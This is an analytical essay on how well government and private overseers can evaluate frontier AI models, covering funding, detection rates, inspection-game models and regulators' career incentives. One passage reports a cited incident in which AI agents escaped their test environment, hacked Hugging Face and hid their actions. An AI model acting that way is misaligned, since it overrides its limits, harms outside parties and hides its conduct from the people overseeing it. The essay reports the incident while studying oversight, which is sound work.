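# Regulatory capacity and the incentive to evaluate the risks of new technology

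## Who checks frontier AI systems, and what regulatory capacity means

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, several governments have opened offices to evaluate these systems by running technical tests of what they can do, how they behave, or whether their safeguards hold. Most of these offices can only ask developers to cooperate, but one in Brussels can fine them.

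Evaluation takes a regulator's money and time today, and the benefit is a harm that doesn't happen. That benefit is hard to show, because nobody sees the harm and nobody can prove that the test prevented it. Most of the people who would have been hurt have no connection to the agency, and many live in other countries, so even a regulator that is sure of the benefit receives very little of it. A regulator that skips evaluation can look just as competent for years. When does a regulator fund enough evaluation to catch unsafe practice, and how much unsafe practice does it miss when it funds less?

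### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is the money, staff, skill, tools, access and legal powers with which a regulator can find and act on unsafe practice. These are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. It needs money for the computing time to run many attempts, and enough staff to finish before the release date, including some with the skill to tell a real intrusion from a lucky accident. The staff need tools, in this case a realistic dummy network for the model to attack, and access to the model, preferably before its public release. If the model does break in, the regulator needs the legal power to delay the release or order a fix. Without access it has nothing to test, and if it lacks only legal powers, it can test just what the developer agrees to show it, and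 the developer can ignore the findings.

For example, the federal agency that defends American critical infrastructure has staff and a mandate, but it still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after the US company Anthropic released it, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The model was markedly better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on its own.

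The same think tank, which is arguing for a bigger budget for the US government's AI testing centre, has broken down the centre's costs. It puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It sets aside an amount for staff and overheads, then adds 8 percent of that amount for computing and 10 percent for outside contracts. Most of the money is therefore for wages, and the think tank expects senior researchers to want more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

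### Detection rates, and two ways of being wrong

An overseer is any body that checks firms, whether a government regulator or a private auditor, rater or certifier. Its detection rate is the probability that it recognizes an unsafe firm or product when it checks one. A missed hazard is an unsafe product that the overseer checks and passes, so with a detection rate of 30 percent, 70 percent of the unsafe products it checks are missed hazards. A false alarm occurs when the overseer calls a safe product unsafe.

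How often an overseer checks models is separate from how well it detects unsafe ones. An overseer that tests half of all models and detects 60 percent of the unsafe ones it tests catches 30 percent of all unsafe models.

A hypothetical example shows why the detection rate matters so much. An overseer checks 100 AI models, 10 of them unsafe, and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the safe ones. With a detection rate of 30 percent, it catches 3 unsafe models and passes the other 7. It also passes 81 of the 90 safe models, so 88 models pass in total and about 8 percent of them are unsafe. The figure was 10 percent before testing, so a pass is very weak evidence of safety. A second overseer with the same false alarm rate but a detection rate of 90 percent passes 82 models, and only 1 of them, a little over 1 percent, is unsafe. An outsider can't easily tell the two overseers' certificates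 apart.

An overseer can always catch more hazards by calling more things unsafe, but one that calls everything unsafe is useless. Catching more hazards without raising more false alarms requires better tests or more time on each case, and both cost money. In AI evaluation, for example, a model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software and instructions around it, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to learn what the model can do at its best. They then have to read through hundreds of pages of its working, as the Institute for Progress describes, to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An office that skips the first step will tend to underrate dangerous abilities, while one that skips the second can err in either direction, and neither omission is obvious from the final score.

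All of this depends on somebody having drawn a line between safe and unsafe, which has only partly happened for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, the first being the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Developers apply different thresholds and judge whether their own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary of the committee's findings. Without a common threshold, two competent overseers could test the same model, see the same behaviour, and disagree about whether it was unsafe.

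### Why a new technology starts with a low detection rate

Car safety is a useful contrast to frontier AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how the US road-safety regulator crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Everyone involved knows roughly what a crash is and how much force a human body can withstand.

Nobody has an equivalent for AI yet. In October 2026 the private firm Scale published a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, its first through a partnership with the US government centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials have worried about this risk for years, but basic tests for it are still being developed. Testing for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model) remains an open research problem.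 AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have made testing harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is moving to a post at Berkeley, says in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked the flight, and so missed whatever it did wrong along the way.

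Accident data are thin as well. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough 2026), recounts that in the summer of 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Overseers can learn a lot from an accident like this, but the UK has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents or near misses, so overseers there hear about them mainly when a company decides to disclose them. An overseer learns its own detection rate by finding out later which of the products it passed were dangerous. If it rarely hears about accidents, it can't do that, and it may believe it catches 90 percent of dangerous products when it catches only 30 percent.

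Checking frontier AI also takes expertise, most of which is inside the firms. Companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because of competition, and the Institute for Progress complains that the briefings that reach policymakers tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Governments can still recruit experts. The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it recruited them while paying less than the private sector. The detection rate for a new technology starts low, but a government can raise it by spending.

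The spending comes early, though. The Institute for Progress estimates that most of the effort goes into building tests, which can then run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic, given how quickly the technology went from chatbots to agents. Even if the institute is right, the first regulator to build a good test pays for something that everyone else can use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes with approval that safety non-profits around the world already use the British institute's evaluation tools. This is excellent for the world, but for a finance ministry deciding whether to pay, it is one more benefit that goes elsewhere.

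### The bodies that check, and what they can compel

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new models before and after their release. Its tests cover cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the arrangement as dependent on developers' goodwill, and in 2024 Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that some developers had not given the institute the pre-release access they had promised. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute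 and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants a separate regulator with powers to delay or prohibit deployment, while AISI supplies the technical evidence. At the start of December 2026 the government was still offering companies the institute's evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, when the Trump administration adopted the phrase "super intelligence" and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyber security, biosecurity and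 chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Other parts of the government have powers that the centre lacks. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them days beforehand, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision.

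The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception among these bodies because it has strong legal powers behind it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), but its evaluation unit has only 36 staff to read the answers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It is unclear so far whether a small team with strong powers catches more problems than highly skilled evaluators without them.

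Private evaluators are companies and non-profits that test models by agreement with developers or governments. METR, an American non-profit, is one of the better known, and Scale builds tests as a business. Private evaluators have no legal powers and no guaranteed access to models. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to work with independent auditors. The accord may bring private evaluators more work, but it gives them no way to require it.

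### Who pays, and what counts as evidence

Overseers get their money in three main ways. The first is an appropriation, which is money that a legislature votes from general taxation. CAISSI receives one of $10 million a year, plus a loan from a federal technology fund. The legislature can cut an appropriation in any budget round, and the public that gains from the testing mostly doesn't know that the office exists. The second is a user fee, which regulated firms pay to fund the regulator's work, as American drug makers do when they apply for approval of a new medicine. Fees can grow with the industry, but they give the regulator a reason to care what the payers think of its speed. The third is the client-pays model, in which the firm being checked chooses and pays its own overseer, as companies do with their financial auditors. Unlike a firm that owes a user fee, it can replace an overseer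 it dislikes. Gifts from industry and philanthropies could be a further source, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to create a foundation that could accept them on behalf of the standards agency.

No single kind of evidence settles whether an overseer's source of funding changes what it finds, or the wider question of when a regulator invests.

Researchers use formal models to work out mathematically what a regulator or auditor would do, given stated costs and rewards. The models are useful for finding which quantity a result depends on, and for showing that a sensible-looking payment scheme could backfire. But because the researchers choose the costs and rewards, the models can't show how large an effect is in any real agency.

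In field experiments, researchers randomly assign pay or rules to real auditors and compare what the auditors report. The best experiments use back-checks, in which a second, independent tester repeats a sample of the first auditor's checks. This is about as close as anyone gets to measuring a detection rate directly. Back-checks work when the second test gives a firm answer, as with smoke from a factory chimney. No second test of that quality exists for whether an AI model would really help someone build a biological weapon, and how far the results apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

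Researchers can't randomly close a national regulator, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which a budget cut or a change in the law affects some offices but not others. Comparing the offices shows what the change did. Ordinary statistical studies compare agencies or years without such an event, and they are easier to misread. Inspectors go where the danger is, so places with many inspections often have many accidents too. Counts of violations are also hard to interpret, because a rise can mean that the regulator got better at finding violations or that firms committed more of them.

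Official inquiries provide documents and testimony about why a regulator failed to investigate, which statistics don't. An inquiry can show that officials knew about a hazard but lacked the staff to pursue it. However, governments hold inquiries after disasters and don't examine equally understaffed agencies that avoided disaster by luck. Inquiries therefore can't show how often limited capacity leads to disaster.

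The AI evaluators' record is the most direct evidence, but it is short, and much of it consists of successes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, which is good evidence that the institute can find them. But its detection rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the models had in total.

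## Models of inspection: when checking is worth its cost

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties, one that would gain by breaking a rule and another that can pay to check whether it has. Game theorists first applied these models to arms control in the 1960s and later to auditing, insurance and pollution, according to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002). A simple version with one regulator and many identical firms can show when the regulator will pay for checks and when those checks deter any firms from breaking the rule.

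A firm gains b by violating a rule and nothing by complying. If the regulator catches a violation, the firm pays a fine F. An inspection costs the regulator c. It catches a violation with probability d, the detection rate, and never raises a false alarm. L is the regulator's own loss from each uncaught violation, such as embarrassment or a budget cut, and it may be much smaller than the public's loss.

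Suppose the regulator and the firms each have to choose before seeing what the other has done. If the regulator always inspected, firms would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. If it never inspected, firms would violate the rules and the regulator would want to start inspecting. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which some firms violate the rules, the regulator inspects some firms, and no one can do better by changing only their own behavior.

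The firm's payoffs determine the inspection rate. If the regulator inspects a share q of firms, a violator gains b and expects to lose qdF in fines. The gain equals the expected fine when q = b/(dF). At a higher rate no firm would violate, and at a lower rate every firm would.

In equilibrium, the violation rate is the one at which an inspection saves the regulator as much as it costs, on average. If a share p of firms violates and an inspection of a violating firm detects the violation with probability d, an inspection finds a violation with probability pd. Each violation found saves the regulator a loss L, so the average saving is pdL, which equals the cost of inspecting, c, when p = c/(dL). Apart from the detection rate, the share of firms that violate therefore depends only on the regulator's costs and losses, and the share inspected depends only on the firms' costs and losses.

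Let c = 1, L = 10, d = 0.5, b = 2 and F = 10. Then 20 percent of firms violate and the regulator inspects 40 percent of all firms. It catches 4 percent of all firms violating, and another 16 percent violate without being caught. The table shows the effect of changing one number while the others stay fixed.

| Change | Firms that violate | Firms the regulator inspects | Firms that violate uncaught |
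|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Fine F doubles to 20 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Detection rate d falls to 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Regulator's loss L falls to 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the detection rate falls to 0.15, a violator that is sure to be inspected expects to pay 1.5 in fines, less than the 2 it gains, so no inspection rate can deter it. The regulator still inspects everyone, because each inspection costs it 1 and saves it 1.5. To an outsider, this regulator would look like the most diligent in the table, even though it misses 85 percent of violations.

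When L falls to 1.5, an inspection saves the regulator at most 0.75, so the regulator never inspects, even though it knows every firm is violating. The harm to the public may be the same as before.

Inspection therefore deters only if dF is greater than b and dL is greater than c. The first condition is hard to meet when tests are poor. If tests detect only 10 percent of violations, the fine has to be more than ten times what the firm gains. A fine at the EU's cap of 3 percent of global turnover would then deter only violations that gain the firm less than 0.3 percent of turnover, even if the AI Office inspected every model.

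### Do higher penalties reduce violations?

The second row of the table is a well-known and disputed claim in political science. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, considers drivers deciding whether to speed. The police respond to what drivers do, so drivers can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain. He uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather.

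In Tsebelis's account, a higher fine reduces speeding at first, but the police then patrol less because they find less to do, and speeding gradually returns to its old rate. The effect of rewards for obeying the law fades too. He extends the argument to regulated industries and concludes that fines don't change how often firms break the rules in equilibrium. Reducing violations requires changing the monitoring agency's payoffs instead. In the worked example, either halving the cost of an inspection or doubling L halves the violation rate to 10 percent.

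His empirical support was thin. He relied mainly on a 1978 review of crime research by Daniel Nagin, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Poor data would produce the same finding even if penalties worked. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reached the same conclusion as his earlier work from two more models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two options. These models make the result harder to dismiss as a quirk of the simplest game, but they add no empirical evidence.

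The claim fails when fines start out too low to deter violations. In the example, raising F from 3 to 5 cuts violations from 100 percent to 20 percent because dF rises above b. Further increases in the fine don't change the violation rate.

The result also requires that the fine not affect the regulator's payoffs. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the payoffs aren't independent. If the agency keeps the fines it collects, catching a violator is worth L + F to it, so 10 percent of firms violate when the fine is 10, and under 7 percent when it is 20. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mostly from British criminal justice, and concludes that severity may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law do.

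A higher fine may still let an agency inspect less if it has little reason of its own to inspect.

### When the regulator moves first

Everything so far assumes that neither side can commit in advance. Suppose instead that the regulator announces it will inspect 41 percent of firms, and the firms believe it. Firms are then better off complying, so they all do. The regulator spends 0.41 per firm. Without the announcement, it inspected almost as many firms, but its costs were 0.4 per firm for inspections and 1.6 for uncaught violations, or 2 in total.

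von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds the same pattern in a longer game, in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over many periods. One possible application is stopping repeated thefts of nuclear material. If the inspector can commit to the random schedule it would have used anyway, the other side obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. A small agency should worry about that last condition, since firms can count its visits too.

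Higher penalties help a regulator that can commit. With F at 20, it can get full compliance by inspecting only a little over 20 percent of firms. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for audits of people who claim benefits or apply for loans. The auditor commits to its audit rates, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, but higher penalties or cheaper audits still can only help. However, an audit in their model always exposes a false claim, which is far better than anyone can expect from tests of AI models.

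A regulator's promise to keep inspecting is hard to honor because, once every firm complies, each inspection costs money and finds no violations, so a finance ministry may question the expense. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, finds that a forward-looking inspector does as well as one that can formally commit, but his inspector faces a population of short-sighted offenders. Frontier AI developers are few, well advised and able to plan years ahead, so they might test whether the regulator will keep inspecting.

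Letting the regulator move first can also backfire. In earlier work, Andreozzi showed that giving an inspector stronger incentives to enforce can increase violations when the inspector leads. This can happen in the worked example if the regulator earns a bounty of 50 for each violation it catches. When neither side can commit, the bounty cuts the violation rate from 20 percent to about 3 percent. When the regulator moves first, it can announce an inspection rate of 41 percent, but then every firm complies and it earns no bounties. If it announces 39 percent, every firm violates. The regulator chooses 39 percent because it then collects 9.75 per firm in bounties and loses only 8.44 to inspections and uncaught violations.

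That takes a bounty more than four times L, the overseer's loss from an uncaught violation, and few governments would offer that much. But if the overseer loses only 1, a bounty just over 4 is enough, so the danger is greatest for overseers that lose little from the violations they miss.

A regulator can sometimes do better by seeing a violation before deciding how hard to investigate than by committing to a level of effort in advance. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study cases such as oil spills, where the authority can see the size of the violation before it investigates, and where catching the polluter undoes some of the harm. Polluters may then commit smaller violations to avoid a serious investigation. The authority does better by waiting if fines are low enough, and by committing if the cost of extra effort rises slowly. An AI regulator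 can rarely wait in this way, because a dangerous capability usually can't be seen until somebody tests for it.

So the dispute about penalties depends largely on whether firms believe that the testing will continue, and they have little reason to believe this if legislators can cut the testing budget every year.

### Investing in a higher detection rate

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but a regulator can raise it by paying for better tests and staff. In the original game, without commitment, the regulator's total cost per firm is c/d, which is 2 when d is 0.5. If the regulator raises d to 0.8, only 12.5 percent of firms violate, it inspects 25 percent, and 10 percent violate without being caught. Its cost falls to 1.25, so it would pay up to 0.75 per firm for the improvement.

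Suppose each uncaught violation costs the public 100. The fall from 16 to 10 percent then saves the public 6 per firm. An upgrade that costs 3 per firm would be worth twice its price to society, but the regulator would turn it down.

L doesn't appear in c/d. It has to be high enough for the regulator to inspect at all. Above that level, a regulator that minds uncaught violations twice as much won't pay any more for a better test, because firms expect it to be stricter and violate less.

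A regulator that starts with bad tests, as AI regulators do, gains little at first from improving them. Raising d from 0.05 to 0.09 saves it nothing, because inspection isn't worthwhile at either level. Going from 0.15 to 0.19 saves 0.4 per firm. Going from 0.19 to 0.21 saves more than 4, because the expected fine then exceeds the gain from violating. After that the returns shrink again, and going from 0.5 to 0.6 saves only about 0.3.

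Initial spending on testing can therefore look wasted, and a government that judged the programme by its early results might cancel it just before it began to work. Real firms differ in what they gain from violating, so in practice compliance would rise more gradually. Still, a larger testing budget may be good value even when a smaller one is poor value because it deters no one.

### Tests for different levels of danger

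A single detection rate describes AI testing crudely, because an evaluator may have good tests for whether a model can explain a known software flaw but hardly any for whether it can run a long attack by itself. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) replaces the single rate with a curve.

In this analysis, danger lies on one scale, and tests are ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. A sensitivity, r, measures how well the tests detect danger at each level. The evaluator's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test comes back positive. By assumption, a test for a danger the model doesn't have always comes back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

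If the model's true level is y, the probability that the estimate comes out at or below some lower level x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

The estimate comes out that low only if every test between x and y misses, which is less likely the more sensitivity there is in that range. The probability of noticing that a model has passed a danger threshold at x is one minus the probability that all of these tests miss.

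Suppose the sensitivity, r, is the same at every level, the model's true level is 10, and the threshold for a warning is 8. With r at 0.5, the evaluator notices that the model has passed the threshold 63 percent of the time, and its estimates of the model's level average about 8. With r at 0.1, it notices 18 percent of the time, and its estimates average 3.7. Weaker tests also delay the warning. A model has to be 1.4 units past the threshold before the evaluator has an even chance of noticing when r is 0.5, and almost 7 units past it when r is 0.1.

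Developing tests too late does similar damage. If nobody has built a test for anything above level 8, the estimate can't exceed 8 however dangerous later models become. Each further unit of progress adds a unit to the error, and a warning set at level 9 never goes off. Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their investment between tests near the current frontier, which let the estimate keep up with progress, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be. They attribute poor testing to uncertainty about how capabilities will grow and to competition between developers. Competition can leave testing short of resources or stop people from acting on a good estimate.

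Danger doesn't fit neatly on one scale, since an AI model may be excellent at hacking and useless at chemistry. The paper also acknowledges that estimating the distribution accurately will usually be difficult. Its model is more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for predicting what a particular office will miss.

In the inspection game, the strength of a regulator's tests affects which violations it can deter. If a firm gains b = 2 from a violation and is fined F = 10 when caught, it is deterred only if the detection rate is above 20 percent. Suppose a violation means releasing a model that is past the danger threshold, and every such release earns the developer the same amount. If test strength r is 0.5, the regulator can deter releases that are about half a unit or more past the threshold. If r is 0.1, it can deter only those more than 2.2 units past it. Weak tests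 therefore leave a wide range of moderately dangerous models that developers can release with little fear of inspection.

### An auditing game for data deletion

In a recent application of inspection models to AI, worse violations are also easier to catch. Privacy laws in Europe and China let people demand that companies delete their personal data, but deleting the data does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning tends to make the model less accurate, so companies have a reason to do it badly.

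Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model a company that chooses how thoroughly to delete data from its AI model and an auditor that chooses how many tests to run. They measure thoroughness by ε, which is small when the AI model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data. The company's loss of performance grows with the square of the share of data it has to delete, divided by ε. Doubling that share therefore quadruples the loss at the same ε. The auditor can't observe ε. If any test fails, the auditor fines the company and orders it to do the deletion properly.

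Lin and colleagues' main result is that the auditor may do best to run fewer tests as deletion requests increase. Thorough deletion becomes more expensive, so the company deletes less thoroughly, and each test is then more likely to expose it. For example, if each test had a 10 percent chance of exposing the company, ten tests would catch it about 65 percent of the time. If the chance rose to 30 percent, three tests would be enough to match that. The auditor saves money, but the data people asked to have deleted is deleted less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues point out that audits in China have recently fallen while requests have risen. This is consistent with their theory, though a shortage of auditors would produce the same pattern.

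They also prove that an auditor gets better value for money if it announces its testing plan before the company acts, which is consistent with the case for moving first. In their experiments with real data, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent and the company's by up to 75 percent, compared with a benchmark from earlier research. These are best cases, and the first figure may owe more to a tiny starting payoff than to the benefits of disclosure, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Deletion also has an exact mathematical definition for the auditor to test against, unlike the safety of a frontier model.

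## Models of what regulators want: blame, expertise and careers

The inspection game takes L, the regulator's own loss from an uncaught violation, as given. But L depends on whether anyone finds out about the violation, whom they blame, and how the blame affects an official's career. Economists and political scientists have modelled these factors, mostly assuming that officials are honest and want to do a good job. Their examples are electricity prices, visas, drugs and banks, so applying their findings to AI testing requires extrapolation.

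### Keeping the industry quiet

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models an official who regulates an electricity company's prices. The company's costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which. The official can be tough and open a price review, which is right if costs are low, or be generous and do nothing, which is right if costs are high. She has some evidence about the costs, which able officials read correctly more often than less able ones do. She knows how able she is, but her future employers and professional peers don't. She wants to make the right decision and wants them to think well of her.

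The company knows its own costs, so it can recognize the regulator's mistakes. It lets her know that it will publicize the truth after a tough decision and keep quiet after a generous one.

Suppose able officials are right 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent, with equal numbers of each. If all officials follow their evidence, outsiders still give an official who does nothing a 50 percent chance of being able. If she is tough, they raise that to 60 percent when she turns out to be right and lower it to 20 percent when she is wrong. An able official who is tough ends up at 56 percent on average, and a less able one at 44 percent. A less able official who cares enough about her reputation is therefore better off doing nothing, even when her evidence points to low costs.

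There is a limit to how often less able officials will ignore evidence of low costs, because if they never acted, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able officials would start acting to look able. With these numbers, they ignore the evidence at most 13 percent of the time, however much they care about their reputations. If able officials were always right and the others only guessed, the figure would be about 50 percent.

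Leaver doesn't model spending on better evidence, but an official who will do nothing regardless of a test's result has no reason to pay for the test. Officials who distrust their own judgement are the most tempted to do nothing, and anyone testing frontier AI with immature methods should distrust theirs. A developer can embarrass an agency that wrongly calls its model dangerous, but has no reason to complain if the agency wrongly passes the model.

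Leaver tested the theory on 99 electric utilities in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. State commissioners served fixed terms. The theory implies that commissioners on shorter terms should open fewer reviews, because they will need another job sooner and so should worry more about their reputations. The rival theory is capture, in which companies buy officials' favour. It implies that commissioners on longer terms should open fewer reviews, because companies have more time to build corrupt relationships with them.

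Utilities were about 6 percentage points more likely, on average, to face a review in a given year when terms lasted six years instead of five. The difference was about 12 points where costs had fallen the most, which is where a review was most likely to be justified, and roughly zero where costs had risen the most. Bills were also lower where terms were longer. Leaver estimates that an extra year saved each household about $20 annually, but her calculation has each household using almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A typical American home uses about a third of that, so the saving was probably nearer $7.

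Leaver argues that experience doesn't explain why reviews were more common under commissioners with longer terms, because reviews dropped as soon as states shortened the terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. The argument is good, but many of the records don't show whether the commission or the company asked for the review.

For AI, the more serious objection is that only one interest group in Leaver's model can expose officials' mistakes. Leaver finds that if outsiders learn the truth after every decision, officials follow their evidence, because less able officials can't hide their mistakes. Independent researchers can expose some of an agency's mistakes by finding dangerous behaviour in an AI model it approved, though usually only after the model's release.

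### When only disappointed applicants complain

Officials can face a similar temptation without any threat from an industry. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) studies officials who grant or refuse something every applicant wants, such as permission to enter a country. Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved. Managers investigate some cases and punish any mistakes they find.

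Suppose an official's judgement is right 80 percent of the time, and her managers investigate every complaint but only 10 percent of approvals. If she refuses an applicant she thinks should be refused, she has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and her managers will certainly find out if she is, because he will complain. If she approves him, she has an 80 percent chance of being wrong but only a 10 percent chance of being investigated, so she approves him because her chance of punishment is only 8 percent.

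Managers can give the official a reason to be honest by checking at least 25 percent of approvals or by ignoring 60 percent of complaints. Ignoring complaints looks bad, but it makes refusals less risky for the official. Prendergast thinks this explains some of what people hate about bureaucracies.

If officials' information is poor enough, managers may stop trying to make them work. In one of Prendergast's examples, effort is almost no burden to the official, but managers don't induce it unless it raises her accuracy above 53 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Below that level, the harm from the distorted checks needed to keep her honest outweighs the benefit of her slightly better judgement. The same could happen at an agency with very weak AI tests.

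As evidence, Prendergast points to the Los Angeles police, who began taking complaints against officers much more seriously in 1998. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. This fits the theory that officers avoided suspects so that they wouldn't draw complaints, but arrests can fall for many reasons.

Prendergast acknowledges that the model works best when the people harmed by a wrong approval don't know about it or aren't organized. This seems true of AI before an accident. A developer would complain quickly if an agency blocked its release, while the future victims of a bad release don't know they will be harmed. They might complain very loudly after an accident.

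Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that feedback such as complaints helps when the people giving it want the same outcome as the agency's managers, and can do harm when they don't. By that standard, an agency should listen closely to a researcher who reports a flaw in an AI model's safeguards and be more careful with a developer who says the tests were unfair.

### Admitting an earlier mistake

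A regulator may also avoid looking for problems in something it has already approved. In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modelled a self-interested bank regulator who knows more than the public about her own ability to judge banks. Concern for her reputation can distort her decisions about when to close a bank, since a closure suggests she failed to keep it out of trouble.

Suppose closing a weak bank today costs the public 10. If the regulator waits, the bank has a 40 percent chance of recovering at no cost and a 60 percent chance of failing later at a cost of 25. Waiting therefore costs the public 15 on average, 5 more than closing the bank now. But waiting also gives the regulator a 40 percent chance of keeping her reputation, which she would certainly lose by closing the bank now.

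She may also have a public-spirited reason to wait. If depositors learn that she misjudged one bank, they may pull their money out of sound banks she licensed.

An agency in this position would spend too little on retesting AI models after release, because a bad result would suggest that it was wrong to pass them earlier. The main argument against this prediction is that people punish cover-ups. In the example, the regulator does better to act at once if a late failure damages her reputation more than 1.67 times as much as an early closure. Whether she expects that much damage depends on how likely someone is to prove later what she knew.

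### Testing for too long

In the models described so far, blame makes officials do too little. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter models product approval, with American drug regulation as the main case, as a decision about when to stop gathering information. The regulator can always wait for more data, and approval is hard to reverse. It should stop when the benefit of another month of testing is smaller than the harm from the delay.

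Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and each month of testing has a 30 percent chance of exposing the danger if it exists. Approving a dangerous product does the public 100 units of harm, and each month of delay does 2. The first month of testing prevents 6 units of harm on average (20 percent of 30 percent of 100), three times the harm from the delay. Each month the product passes lowers the chance that it is dangerous. After four such months that chance is 5.7 percent, and the regulator should approve the product, because another month of testing would prevent only 1.7 units of harm, less than the delay would cause.

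A regulator that takes the full blame for harm but only a quarter of the blame for delay would test for eight months. Blame can be unequal in this way because people who suffer from a bad drug can point to the agency that approved it, while people who would have benefited from a delayed drug may never learn that it existed. The extra four months of testing prevent harm worth 4.3 but cause the public losses of nearly 8 from delay. The regulator is therefore too slow, even if nobody has bribed or threatened it.

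If the blame is reversed, so that the regulator feels the full loss from delay but less than a third of the harm from the product, it approves the product without any testing. Carpenter's theory therefore doesn't imply that regulators are cautious in general. It also explains why an agency might approve a drug quickly without being under the manufacturer's influence, since organized patients can make a delay as embarrassing to the agency as an accident.

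This mechanism probably matters less for AI, because most AI evaluators can't hold a model back and the developer decides when testing stops. Blame also requires tracing the harm to its source. Investigators can often link an injury to a particular drug, but they may never learn which AI model helped a hacker, let alone which office tested it. Even an overcautious regulator may underspend on better tests, because much of the value of a quicker test is the delay it saves, and this regulator gives delay little weight.

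Some delay can be useful. Prendergast finds that managers may give officials more time than the information alone would justify, because an official who is more confident in her judgment is more willing to refuse.

### Learning skills that nobody lets you use

Good tests also need experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why an official would become one when the government can't pay her directly for doing so. In their model, a legislature decides how much discretion officials have, meaning how far they can depart from a default policy. "Zealots" care about the policy, "slackers" care only about pay and effort, and the legislature can't tell them apart. Expertise takes effort to acquire and loses at least some of its value outside government, where pay is higher.

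Slackers never become experts, and they leave for better pay. Zealots may become experts and stay if the legislature gives experts more freedom to shape policy, but they then pull policy towards their own views. If the legislature won't accept this, it gets officials who know little and carry out the default policy. It can't get neutral experts, because nothing in the model would make a neutral person do the work of becoming an expert.

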